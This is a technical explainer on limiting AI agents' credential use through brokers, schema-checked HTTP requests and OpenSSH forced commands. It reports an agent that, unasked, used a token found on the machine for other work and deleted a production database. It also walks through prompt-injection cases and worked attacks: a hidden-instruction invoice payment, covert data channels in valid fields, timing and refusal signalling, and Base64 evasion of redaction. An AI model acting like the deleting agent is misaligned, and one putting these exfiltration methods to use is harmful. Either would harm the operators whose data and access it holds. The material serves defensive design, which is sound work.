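# Schema-Constrained HTTP Requests and Broker-Run SSH Commands as Limits on an AI Agent's Use of Credentials

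## How agents come to hold credentials, and what a broker changes

A credential broker is a trusted program that holds API keys, SSH keys and other secrets for an AI agent and decides which uses of them to allow. An API key is a string that a program sends to an online service to prove its right to act there. An SSH key lets its holder log in to a remote machine and run commands on it. Without a broker, the agent holds these keys itself and can both use them and give them away. Broker designs from 2026 differ mainly in how much of a request the broker checks and who carries it out. In strict designs, the broker accepts a web (HTTP) request only if it fits a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and types a request may contain. The broker also runs SSH commands itself and returns only their output.

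An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model reads a description of each tool and writes a call with its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tool call is the right moment to check permission. The person who asked for the task, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties, and the service can infer little from a valid key about what the person wanted.

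### How the keys reach the agent

Most agents inherit their keys from the account they run under. A coding agent on a developer's laptop, for example, has the developer's permissions, so it can read what the developer's other programs can read. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) says this typically includes an SSH key, a GitHub access token, a cloud profile and a configuration file containing a token for the npm package registry. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a broker design that combines schema-checked HTTP requests with broker-run SSH commands, names three routes: environment variables, local files and forwarding sockets. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. A forwarding socket leads to an SSH authentication agent, a helper program (unrelated to AI agents) that acts as a signing oracle,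 meaning it signs login requests without revealing the key. None of these routes requires anyone to decide that the AI agent should have the credential.

Keys can also leak from the files that hold them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. It found 520 that leaked credentials, and the most common cause was ordinary debugging. In skills that were careless rather than malicious, 1,007 of 1,371 issues came from print or log statements. Agent frameworks copy what a script prints into the text the model reads, so the model can repeat a logged key to anyone who asks.

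A copy is valuable because most of these secrets are bearer credentials. *RFC 6750*, the web standard for bearer tokens (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use. An SSH client logs in by signing a challenge and never sends its private key, but anyone who copies an unprotected key file can use it just as well, and Ganesan counts it as a bearer secret too. Such secrets are common in agent tooling. Ganesan cites an analysis by the company Astrix Security of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that can issue narrower tokens with an expiry date.

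### Untrusted text and borrowed authority

A conventional program with a bearer credential makes the calls its author wrote, while an agent chooses its calls based on what it reads. Strangers write much of that material, including bug reports, web pages, emails, and the source code of third-party packages. Prompt injection is text in such material that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

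David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers should not count on a complete fix for prompt injection. SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs input as a command, can be fixed with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such internal division; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C grants that training and careful marking of untrusted text make an attack less likely to succeed, but argues that designers should assume some attacks will. The more dependable safeguards are therefore ordinary, deterministic ones that limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

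David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for another purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, which the user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had no way to specify whether a write should use its own authority or the user's. An agent can be misused in a similar way because it acts with the user's authority but can take instructions from a stranger's text.

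Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows the same structure with a present-day agent, and Ganesan includes it among five documented incidents. The researchers staged the attack on demo repositories, placing a malicious issue in a public one. A user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub through an MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched material from the user's private repositories, and published it in a pull request on the public one. This exposed the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Ganesan identifies the root cause as the token's scope, which covered every repository the user could reach.

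### Disclosure and misuse

The agent in that demonstration misused the GitHub token without the token being stolen or disclosed. It made authenticated calls that GitHub correctly accepted, and the harm came from what those calls did. A broker that only hides the token would not have prevented the harm, because the agent never needed to see the token.

The attack method "Comment and Control" shows the other harm, disclosure of the credential itself. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed the method in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run inside GitHub's automation service. A crafted pull-request title was enough to hijack them, and by Ganesan's summary they leaked the repository's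 secrets through GitHub itself. Whoever has a leaked key can use it later, from another machine, for purposes unrelated to the agent's task, and rules on the agent's tools can't prevent this. Only the provider can, by revoking the key or refusing the call.

An agent can also do damage with no attacker present. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, kept on the hosting platform Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and sent one request to delete a storage volume, which Railway's API carried out at once. Nobody had asked for the deletion; the agent had judged it a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports the PocketOS founder's statement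 that the company had created the token only to add and remove custom domains and did not know that it covered the whole API. The incident took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data and extended to API deletions the 48-hour undo period that its dashboard already had.

This agent was mistaken, not compromised. A rule against deleting volumes would have stopped the mistake, but against an attacker it would protect little besides the volumes. An attacker can look for other permitted actions that serve their purpose, and can rewrite the planted text after each failure. A mistaken agent doesn't search in this way, though it may still get past a barrier while doing its task, as this one did when it used a token meant for other work.

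### Four ways to keep the key

In the simplest arrangement, the agent holds the key. Both harms are then possible, limited only by the restrictions the provider attached to the key.

A broker can instead give the agent a short-lived token. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman 2026, an Internet-Draft expiring 30 September 2026) recommends that the broker use the long-lived key to mint a token with narrow permissions that lasts seconds to minutes. The agent then uses the token to call the service directly. Because the agent holds a real credential during that time, the draft also calls for binding each token to a key pair that the agent generates, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. However, the broker does not see the calls, and the provider's token system limits how narrow the permissions can be.

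Under credential injection, the agent never receives a working credential, so it cannot print or send one. It writes its request as usual, and a proxy outside its environment adds the real key on the way out. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends this pattern for deployments that need extra protection. Docker's *Credentials* describes a shipped implementation in which a proxy on the host machine overwrites the authentication header of each matching request, while the agent's sandbox contains only a placeholder value. The agent still writes the request, and whether anything checks its contents depends on the proxy.

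In the strictest arrangement, the broker builds the request or runs the command itself. Jin and colleagues describe their HTTP component as a constrained request constructor rather than a general-purpose proxy, which would let the agent redirect requests and change their contents. The agent supplies some values, and the broker sends the resulting request only if it is acceptable. For SSH, the broker logs in with its own key and executes the command. This arrangement is not sharply distinct from injection, since a proxy that checks every field of a request controls much the same things as a broker that assembles one.

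The last three arrangements all fail if the agent can find another copy of the key, as the PocketOS agent did. Hartman therefore wants the network to block direct calls to the service, because a compromised agent will not go through the broker voluntarily. A broker also gathers many keys in one place. In a supply-chain attack in March 2026, attackers planted a credential stealer in the published packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for dozens of AI providers. The keys inside a broker are still bearer credentials, as Ganesan points out, so anyone who breaks into the broker gets everything the agent would have had.

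### What the provider allows and what the broker allows

Let P be the set of actions that the provider allows with a given key, and B the set that the broker allows. An agent that holds the key can do everything in P, from anywhere, until someone revokes the key, and so can anyone the agent gives it to. An agent that must go through the broker can do only what both the provider and the broker allow, P ∩ B. A broad broker rule cannot add to the key's powers, because the provider still refuses any action outside P.

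If H is the harmful part of P and U the useful part, then:

- residual risk is H ∩ B, the harm still possible through actions the broker allows;
- lost expressiveness is U \ B, the useful actions that the key would permit but the broker refuses or cannot describe.

A short-lived token shrinks P itself for a few minutes. A proxy that checks only the destination of a request leaves all of P for that service inside B, so it prevents the agent from disclosing the key but does not reduce the agent's ability to misuse it.

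In a hypothetical example inspired by the PocketOS token, a hosting key permits six actions. The agent manages a website's domains and must find out why a new one does not work. The broker allows only the three actions that concern domains.

| Action in P | In B? | Effect of the broker's rule |
|---|---|---|
| List domains | Yes | Useful action kept |
| Add a domain | Yes | Useful action kept |
| Remove a domain | Yes | Useful action kept; residual risk if the domain is the live one |
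| Read the service's logs | No | Lost expressiveness |
| Restart the service | No | Lost expressiveness |
| Delete a storage volume | No | Harm prevented |

The volume is safe, but the agent can still take the site offline by removing the wrong domain, and it cannot read the logs that might explain a fault. Adding log access to B would fix the second problem but create a new risk, because logs may contain customers' data. If the broker also checks the argument and allows the agent to remove only domains whose names begin with "test-", it eliminates most of the remaining risk while keeping most of the usefulness. Railway's own tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, can be limited to an account, workspace, project or environment, but not to a type of action. A broker can add limits that the provider doesn't offer, provided that someone can write the rule.

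A simulation in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) shows how far B can shrink. It ran 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. In each scenario, an attacker controlled a sub-agent, an agent that another agent has given part of a task. The sub-agent could always reach all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer credential, but only 1.5 on average through a broker. The average was this low because the test's broker allowed exactly the actions in the sub-task, and real tasks rarely come with such an exact list. The test also did not measure how harmful the remaining actions were, or how often an honest agent would have needed an action outside the list.

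Sets of single actions also do not capture harm that arises from a sequence. In the GitHub demonstration, the user might well have wanted the agent to read a private repository or to open a public pull request, but the salary leaked only because the agent did both. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, so that B depends on what the agent has already done. That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent that has to fix a library in one repository and update the program that uses it in another.

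## CapSeal: HTTP requests that must fit a schema

CapSeal runs its broker on the same machine as the agent. Jin and colleagues wrote the prototype in Rust and added an adapter for MCP, so the broker appears to the agent as a few ordinary tools. To call a web service, the agent first asks for a capability handle, a reference that lets one session ask the broker for one scoped kind of action and is useless elsewhere. The scope limits the grant by, for example, host, path and number of calls. The agent then submits the handle with a request body, and the broker decides whether to send the request.

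### Trust assumptions

Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence the agent's prompts, the documents it retrieves and the descriptions of its tools. Such an attacker can make the agent ask for capabilities and submit request bodies written to get past the checks. The attacker may also control remote services, or the network beyond the broker. They exclude an attacker with root access to the machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace the broker. They also assume that the broker, the policy engine that decides on grants, the secret store and the audit log work correctly, and that the operating system keeps processes apart and correctly reports which process is calling.

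Programs running under one user account on a laptop can usually read the same files, so keeping processes apart takes some care. Glama's *Credential Broker MCP* documents a similar pre-release broker. Its developers consider an agent's identity a real boundary only if the broker runs under its own operating-system account and only that account can read the policy and audit files. CapSeal's assumption requires much the same separation in practice.

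CapSeal also relies on one program, the broker, to grant capabilities, enforce them and record their use. Hartman's *CB4A* instead bars the component that approves requests from handling credentials, so that a flaw in the policy code can't expose a key directly. CapSeal can pass policy decisions to an external engine, and it denies the request if that engine doesn't respond in time. But the code that enforces the scope still runs in the broker, which holds the keys.

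### From registration to audit export

A request goes through six stages:

1. Registration. The adapter opens a session over a Unix domain socket, a connection between two programs on one machine. The broker asks the operating system who is calling, so a program can't simply claim to be another one.
2. Capability request. The agent states an intent and names a type of capability, a credential and a scope.
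3. Policy evaluation. The policy engine grants the request, denies it or demands a further approval.
4. Invocation. The agent submits the handle, the request body and some data that guards against replay, meaning the reuse of a captured message.
5. Mediated execution. The broker checks the request, adds the key and sends it.
6. Audit export. The broker produces cryptographic evidence from its append-only log, in which anyone who checks can detect a later alteration.

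The replay data consist of a sequence number that must rise with every message, a nonce (a value the session may use only once) and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker accepts an invocation only if its session is active, its handle is valid and unexpired, its replay data are fresh and its call quota has not run out. A thief cannot use a handle copied from a log, because the handle works only in its own session.

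A hijacked agent does not need to replay old messages, because it is already in the legitimate session and can send a new one with the correct next number. The limits in this group that help against prompt injection are the expiry time and the quota, which bound how long and how often the agent can misuse a grant. Both still depend on the policy engine, because the agent proposes its own scope and can ask for a new handle when the old one runs out. Jin and colleagues describe a quota on calls but no limit on the number of handles, so whoever writes the policy has to add one.

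### The checks on one request

The paper's example is a capability for a chat service that works like OpenAI's. The agent asks to use a stored key named OPENAI_API_KEY, and the scope allows only a POST request to one path on one host.

| Part of the request | What the broker requires | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | Changing or deleting things with other methods |
| Host | api.example.com | Sending the key to another server |
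| Path | /v1/chat/completions | Using the key for the service's other functions |
| Size | At most a set number of bytes | Sending data in bulk in one call |
| Headers | Only names on a list, and no authorization header from the agent | Acting under a different key |
| Body | Must fit version 1 of a schema named ChatCompletionRequest | Adding fields or changing their types |

The rule against authorization headers is needed even though the broker adds the right key. Without the rule, an attacker could have the agent supply the attacker's own key for the same service, and the data would go to an approved host and path but end up in the attacker's account.

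In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same checks for any broker. They say ordinary code outside the model should examine the host, method, path and schema of each request, because hiding a token from the model doesn't limit what the token can be used for.

Jin and colleagues describe the order of the last steps in two ways. In one passage, the broker checks the headers, adds the key, and then compares the body with the schema. Later in the same section, and again in their account of the general control flow, the broker finishes every check before using the key. If the code has no bugs, the two orders look the same from outside, because neither lets a malformed request leave the machine. But checking first is safer when something fails. If the broker adds the key early, the request already contains it while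 a validator processes a body that an attacker may have written, so a crash report, debug log or error message that quotes the request would contain the key. Careless logging of this sort was the most common cause of leaks in the agent skills that Chen and colleagues examined.

A broker can also go wrong by checking one version of a request and sending another. If a JSON body contains the field "amount" twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the broker might approve 10 while the service pays 10,000. The pre-release broker on Glama avoids the equivalent problem with web addresses by converting each address to a standard form once, using that form for both the policy check and the outgoing request, and rejecting ambiguous encodings. For bodies, a broker can parse the agent's JSON, check the resulting values and write a new body from them. Jin and colleagues call their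 component a request constructor, which suggests this approach, but they don't say whether it writes a new body or forwards the agent's text.

### JSON Type Definition

The example's schema is in JSON Type Definition (JTD), a language for describing JSON, the text format that most web APIs use. The paper names the schema but doesn't print it, so readers can only infer what it might allow from what JTD can express. Carion (2020) designed JTD mainly so that programmers could generate code from schemas and get the same validation results everywhere. Its specification, *JSON Type Definition* (RFC 8927), is Experimental and does not represent an Internet Engineering Task Force consensus. Every JTD schema takes one of eight forms.

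| Form | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Empty | Any value |
| Type | A boolean, a string, a timestamp or a number of a named type |
| Enum | One string from a fixed list |
| Elements | A list whose items all fit one schema |
| Properties | An object with named fields, some required and some optional |
| Values | An object with any field names, whose values all fit one schema |
| Discriminator | An object in which one field's value selects the schema for the others |
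| Ref | Whatever a named definition in the same schema accepts |

By default, the properties form rejects any field that the schema doesn't list. This is the most useful behaviour for a broker, because an attacker can't add a field that the schema's author never considered. The author can turn this check off by setting "additionalProperties" to true.

JTD cannot limit the length of a string or require it to match a custom pattern. The only built-in pattern is the timestamp type, which requires a standard date format. Integers can be limited only to the ranges of common machine types. The maximum for an unsigned integer is 255 for 8 bits, 65,535 for 16 bits and 4,294,967,295 for 32 bits. The floating-point types accept any JSON number, and lists can be of any length.

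Schemas also can't express most relations between fields. A discriminator can require a payment number for a request of type "refund" and a due date for one of type "invoice", but it can't require a refund to be smaller than the original payment or an end date to follow a start date.

Carion left these things out on purpose, so that every schema would correspond to a type in mainstream programming languages. The omissions matter only when someone uses JTD as a security control, which was not among its main goals. The standard lets schemas carry extra "metadata", which may affect validation if the parties using them agree. Only the broker has to interpret its schemas, so it could define a maximum length in the metadata. It could also use JSON Schema, which has keywords for length, patterns and numeric ranges. CapSeal's byte limit on the whole body closes part of the gap, but it applies to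 all the fields together.

### A payment schema

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices that arrive by email. The broker allows it to POST to the payment path of the company's bank, with a body that fits this schema:

```json
{
  "properties": {
    "supplier_id":  { "type": "string" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "uint32" },
    "category":     { "enum": ["rent", "power", "travel", "software",
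                               "legal", "repairs", "supplies", "other"] }
  },
  "optionalProperties": {
    "memo": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

An attacker sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different bank account. The agent obeys and submits:

```json
{
  "supplier_id": "S-204",
  "amount_cents": 48000,
  "category": "repairs",
  "pay_to_account": "attacker-account"
}
```

The broker rejects this because the schema has no field called "pay_to_account". The bank's API may well support such a field, in which case an agent with the raw key could have used it. The attacker, who also happens to be a registered supplier, rewrites the instructions, and the agent now submits:

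```json
{
  "supplier_id": "S-977",
  "amount_cents": 4800000,
  "category": "repairs",
  "memo": "Payroll: Ortiz 81200, Lind 77450, Marsh 69900"
}
```

This request fits the schema. It pays the attacker $48,000 and, if the bank prints the memo on the recipient's statement, also reveals three salaries.

The schema's author can easily fix some of this by replacing the free "supplier_id" with an enum of approved suppliers and dropping the memo. The amount is harder to limit because JTD can cap a number only by its integer width. In cents, an unsigned 16-bit integer allows payments up to $655.35 and an unsigned 32-bit one up to $42,949,672.95, with no option in between. A company that wants a $5,000 limit has to write it as a separate rule.

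A better schema language could express the $5,000 limit, but it would not catch a forged invoice for $480 from an approved supplier. To catch that, the broker would have to compare the payment with a purchase order, which is not part of the request. The broker also checks each request against the schema separately, so twenty valid payments of $600 would pass unless the quota or another rule stopped them.

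### How much data a valid request can carry

An attacker can hide data in any value the agent is free to choose, not just in an obvious place like the memo. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies a standard result from information theory to agents' tool calls. A noiseless channel carries log₂ M bits per use, where M is the number of symbols the receiver can tell apart. The "category" field has eight possible values, so it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent and the attacker agree that "rent" means 000, "power" means 001, and so on, ten payments carry 30 bits.

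| What the agent varies | Possible values | Bits per call |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a memo is present | 2 | 1 |
| The category | 8 | 3 |
| The last two digits of the amount | 100 | 6.6 |
| The whole amount | 2³² | 32 |
| A memo of 2,000 bytes | up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ | up to 16,000 |

The bits from independent choices add because the numbers of possibilities multiply. The memo's 16,000 bits is 2,000 bytes times 8 bits per byte, which is an upper bound because JSON strings must be valid Unicode and many byte sequences are not. Base64, a common encoding that writes arbitrary data in plain characters, carries 6 bits per byte, so the memo could still hold 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, of data in each call. Sending 16,000 bits through the category field would take 5,334 calls.

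Thirty bits can't hold a 128-bit key, but they have about 1.07 billion possible values, enough to encode any nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number. A quota of ten calls and a strict enum therefore prevent the theft of a customer database but still allow the theft of one valuable fact about one customer.

Length limits help in the same gradual way. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor for tool calls that derives some limits from field names and types. Fields with names such as "comment" or "description" may hold up to 100 characters, and other optional strings up to 50. No argument may exceed 10,000 characters, and an agent may call each tool at most 100 times per session. Fifty printable ASCII characters can carry about 330 bits, more than a 256-bit key, and a hundred calls with one such string each could carry about 4 kilobytes.

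These capacities matter only if the attacker can read what arrives. A supplier can see the memo on its own payment, but the category might appear only in the company's internal accounts. The paper's chat example has a very high capacity because the endpoint sends free text to a model. That text goes to the account that owns the stored key, so an attacker gains little unless they can read that account's history or the service's replies lead to another leak.

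*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the same measure, capacity, to rank data types from booleans to enums to strings. Its planner can have an isolated model read an untrusted email and return only a yes or no. A policy may then let that answer influence an important action, because the email contributed at most one bit. The same policy can refuse an unrestricted string from that email. A broker's author could apply the ranking in the other direction, to the agent's requests, and require human approval for any that contain free text.

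The table assumes that only field values reach the service. If the broker forwards the agent's own text, the formatting can also carry data. Carion specifies that 10, 10.0 and 1.0e1 all count as the integer ten, so the choice among them can encode information. JSON also permits spaces and tabs between elements, and each choice between the two can encode one bit, so a valid payment request could hold thousands of hidden bits. Only someone who sees the raw request could read them, but CapSeal's threat model includes an attacker who controls the remote service and would see it. A broker that writes a new body from the parsed values removes this channel without restricting an honest agent.

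### Refusals and timing

A refused request sends nothing to the service, but the agent can still learn from the refusal. In Chinaei's main example, an injected instruction makes an agent try to read a file of password data on a Linux machine. A monitor denies the read, but the agent learns from the error that the file exists and sends that fact in an email. A filter that tracks copied data misses the leak, because the agent never received any data from the file. Chinaei also describes a slower version in which the agent tries many resources and reports the pattern of permissions and refusals.

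JTD makes this easier if the broker passes on its standard error messages. Carion defines an error format that identifies each failing part of the request and the schema rule it violated, and a validator reports errors in several fields at once. If the payment schema contains an enum of approved suppliers, the agent can put a deliberate mistake in "amount_cents", so that the broker never sends the payment, and then try one supplier after another. Whenever the error list contains only the amount error, the supplier is approved. The attacker can thus learn who the company does business with.

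If the broker returned the same uninformative refusal for every failure, honest agents that made mistakes wouldn't know which field to correct. The pre-release broker on Glama has a tool that reports whether a request would succeed and which rule decides it, without contacting the service. This helps an agent write its first request, but it is equally useful to an attacker mapping the rules. A sensible compromise might be to give details about a field's type, keep the contents of sensitive lists secret, and count failed attempts against the quota.

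Chinaei's monitor links every denial to the agent's next tool call and blocks that call. It stopped the email in a staged test of the password-file attack. Chinaei acknowledges that it can also block harmless calls that follow a denial. This would happen often with a schema-checking broker, since the most natural call after a refusal is the corrected request.

Timing is harder to control. An agent can convey up to 5.9 bits by choosing which second of a minute to make a payment in, about twice as much as the category field carries. A missing payment can also be a signal, so Metere counts a refusal as one more symbol, and eight permitted values then carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Chinaei does not claim to stop timing channels, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* leaves them outside its model, and Jin and colleagues exclude side channels below the level of the broker's own protocol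 events. A broker could send payments in batches at fixed times, which would work for monthly invoices but not for a chat service.

### Cleaning the response

The response can contain the key, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages and diagnostic endpoints may return every header they receive. Jin and colleagues say only that the HTTP executor "sanitizes credentials in responses" and don't describe the method.

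The usual method is string matching, in which the broker searches the response for the key and replaces it with asterisks or a similar mark. This works only if the key appears in a form that the broker searches for. For example, the key "key-4417" becomes "a2V5LTQ0MTc=" in Base64. The broker can search for that string as well, but if the service encodes the whole header value "Bearer key-4417", the result is "QmVhcmVyIGtleS00NDE3", which neither search matches. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, and the seven characters before the key shift its position within those groups. Anyone who sees the encoded header can easily decode it and read the key.

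GitHub does this kind of redaction on a large scale in Actions, its automation service. It automatically masks stored secrets in job logs but warns that it can't guarantee the result, because a secret can change form in many ways. Attackers exploited this weakness in March 2025. *Your Workflow Log Is Not a Vault* (2026) recounts how malicious code in a shared component read secrets from the memory of the machines running the jobs, encoded them twice in Base64 and printed them in the logs. The logs of public projects were often open to anyone.

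This can go wrong even without an attacker. Datadog warns developers against storing several values as one JSON secret on GitHub. When a job extracts one of the values, the extracted string doesn't match the stored secret, so GitHub doesn't automatically mask it.

The pre-release broker on Glama searches for six forms of each secret, including two kinds of Base64, two encodings for web addresses and forms, and alternative Unicode spellings. Its developers concede that string matching fails if the service applies a one-way function to the secret. Reversible changes outside the list are a bigger concern because a reader can undo them. For example, the service might return the secret backwards or split it between two fields, and no list can cover every such change.

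The broker can instead return less. By default, the same pre-release broker gives the agent only metadata about a response, and an operator has to permit the body for each operation. kcirtapfromspace's *adversarial security review* (February 2026) of a different secrets broker judges pattern-based redaction insufficient as the main control and similarly recommends returning only the exit code and the length of a command's output. This limit would hardly affect the payment agent, which needs little more than confirmation that the payment went through, but it would defeat the purpose of the chat capability, because the agent needs the model's answer.

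Redaction mainly helps when a benign service repeats the key in its response, because a hijacked agent could otherwise pass the key on to someone else. It doesn't help when an attacker controls the approved host, since the attacker already receives the key in the request. The host restriction has to prevent that case.

### What the schema rules out

Strict checks also prevent the agent from taking some useful actions. For example, many chat services stream an answer in pieces as the model generates it, but a broker that searches the complete response for the key can't pass on the pieces as they arrive. It could search while streaming, but the key might span two pieces, so for a 40-character key it may have to hold back the last 39 characters each time. It would also have to do this for every encoded form of the key.

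The path rule can cut off lists that span several pages. In the example from GitHub's *About pagination*, a program requests a project's issues at /repos/octocat/Spoon-Knife/issues, and GitHub returns the first few with a link to the next page under /repositories/1300192/issues. A broker that permits only the original path refuses the request for the next page, so the agent sees only the first. The author could instead let the agent add a page number to the original path, but that may also stop working. GitLab's tool for importing projects from GitHub resumed interrupted imports by page number, and its developers found that such requests could fail for large projects. GitHub had apparently begun to require a cursor, a marker that it supplies in the link to the next page.

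File uploads break several rules. To attach a file to a software release on GitHub, a program must first create the release and then send the file to an address that GitHub returns. GitHub expects raw binary data, not JSON, according to Qodex's *Upload a release asset*, a copy of GitHub's documentation. A comment in the source code of Docs.rs' *sr-github 3.3.7* shows that the address is on a separate host, uploads.github.com. The broker must therefore allow a second host and a path that depends on an earlier response. A JTD schema can't check the contents of a binary file. The operator can limit the file's size and declared type, but the agent can still upload almost anything.

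Some APIs put a whole program into one string. In GraphQL, a query language for APIs, a request typically has a text field that specifies which data to read or change, and all operations usually go to the same path. JTD can accept any string in that field, which permits every operation, or an enum of complete queries approved in advance. The enum is workable, and the agent can still supply variables in a separate object. But the agent can't write a new query to answer an unexpected question, which is often the reason for using a language model.

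Schemas also need maintenance. A new endpoint needs a new scope and schema before the agent can use it. If the bank in the earlier example adds an optional "due_date" field, the broker rejects requests that include it until someone edits the schema. Setting "additionalProperties" to true would avoid that work, but it would also let "pay_to_account" through. Providers change their APIs on their own schedule, and different editions of a product may use different API versions. GitHub's example requests for its hosted service specify API version 2026-03-10, while the equivalent examples for self-hosted servers specify 2022-11-28, so a schema for one version may not fit the other.

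Even the rule for adding the key can be wrong. Kenney and colleagues found this with Corvic Security Vault, their own company's broker. The vault was set to put a key in the authorization header, but a provider of US economic data expected it in the URL and refused the call. The agent got no data, but nothing leaked.

Most outdated rules fail in this safe but inconvenient way. The dangerous exceptions are loose fields whose meaning changes. If a chat schema accepts any string as the model name, the agent can use a new model at ten times the price on the day the provider releases it. Checks on optional values can also fail open. In the broker that kcirtapfromspace reviewed, a policy could restrict which secrets a client might name, but it checked only the names in a list the client supplied, so an empty list passed. CapSeal's policy must likewise refuse a capability request that omits the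 schema, because without one the broker would send any body within the size limit.

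## OpenSSH: what a server and a key can already restrict

A broker can check an HTTP request field by field, but an SSH command is a single line of text. The remote machine normally passes that line to a shell, a program that interprets text as commands. Administrators have still restricted SSH keys for decades, mostly with controls in OpenSSH, the widely used SSH software from the OpenBSD project. The server enforces several of these controls, so they apply even to someone who has stolen the key.

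### From connection to command

An SSH login uses two key pairs. The host key identifies the server, and the user key identifies the person or program logging in. The owner of a pair signs data with the private half, and anyone with the public half can check the signature. OpenBSD's *sshd* manual, which documents the server program, describes a login in roughly this order:

1. The server sends its public host key, and the client compares it with the one it has on file for that server. The two sides agree on a session key that encrypts the rest of the connection.
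2. The client names an account on the server and signs a login request with the user key. The server accepts the request if the account's authorized_keys file lists the matching public key.
3. The client asks for an interactive shell, a single command or a subsystem such as file transfer.

The host key check exposes an impostor server if the client already has the right host key. The signature on the login request covers an identifier unique to that session, so nobody can record the signature and use it for another login.

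### One string for the remote shell

*The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006, RFC 4254) defines an "exec" request that carries the command as one string. According to OpenBSD's *ssh* manual, the client accepts a command with separate arguments but joins them with spaces before sending them. The server then starts the account's login shell and passes it the string to run.

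Suppose an AI agent is allowed to read a website's log files. A program on the agent's side builds each SSH command as a list and checks that the command is "tail", which prints the end of a file, and that the last argument begins with "/var/log/site/". A prompt injection makes the agent supply a path that passes this check but contains a space and a semicolon.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Argument list on the client | `tail`, `-n`, `50`, `/var/log/site/may errors.log; id` |
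| String that ssh sends | `tail -n 50 /var/log/site/may errors.log; id` |
| First command the remote shell runs | `tail` with the arguments `-n`, `50`, `/var/log/site/may` and `errors.log` |
| Second command the remote shell runs | `id` |

The shell splits the path at the space and treats the semicolon as the end of a command. Here the extra command only prints the account's name, but an attacker could put any command there.

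The client prevents this by wrapping each argument in single quotes, so the string ends in `'/var/log/site/may errors.log; id'`. The remote shell then passes that text to `tail` as a single file name, and `tail` reports that no such file exists. The client must also replace any single quote inside an argument with `'\''`, or the attacker can close the quotation early. Quoting does not ensure that the path is acceptable. The argument `/var/log/site/../../../etc/passwd` starts with the right directory and contains nothing the shell would misread, but it resolves to the machine's list of accounts.

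OpenSSH's developers can't easily build quoting into the client. Wang (2023), in *command [argument ...] in ssh(1)*, pointed out on their mailing list that accounts can use different shells, so no method of quoting works for all of them. Wang proposed a prominent warning in the manual or, more drastically, removing separate arguments from the client. Stuge (2023) explained in the same thread that the server can't bypass the shell either, because it receives a string, not an argument list it could pass to a program. Michael, in *Proposal*, suggested an option to quote every argument for the common POSIX family of shells, and a separate tool called *sshexec* keeps arguments apart in a similar way. The July 2026 manual still describes joining arguments with spaces.

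Quoting by hand is easy to get wrong because the command often passes through a local shell first. In the same thread, Glaser (2023) wrongly corrected someone's example, `"ls -l a\ b"`, saying the local shell would remove the backslash. A POSIX shell keeps a backslash before a space inside double quotes.

Injected text can also run as a command on the local machine. OpenSSH 10.3, released in April 2026, fixed a case in which the client checked user names for shell characters too late. It also added checks on the names of jump hosts, the intermediate servers used to reach another server. According to the release notes, exposing these names directly to an attacker is "a terrible idea to begin with". A broker that runs the SSH client should therefore take host and account names from its own configuration, not from the agent.

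### Forced commands

A server can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the command that the client requests. Each line of an authorized_keys file contains one public key, and the administrator can put options in front of it. With the "command" option, the server runs a fixed command whenever someone logs in with that key. It stores the client's text in an environment variable called SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND, which the fixed program can read as data. The log-reading agent's key might have this line:

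```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/show-log" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... log-agent
```

The program show-log could be a short script:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
case "$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND" in
  errors) exec tail -n 50 "/var/log/site/may errors.log" ;;
  access) exec tail -n 50 "/var/log/site/access.log" ;;
  *)      echo "not allowed" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

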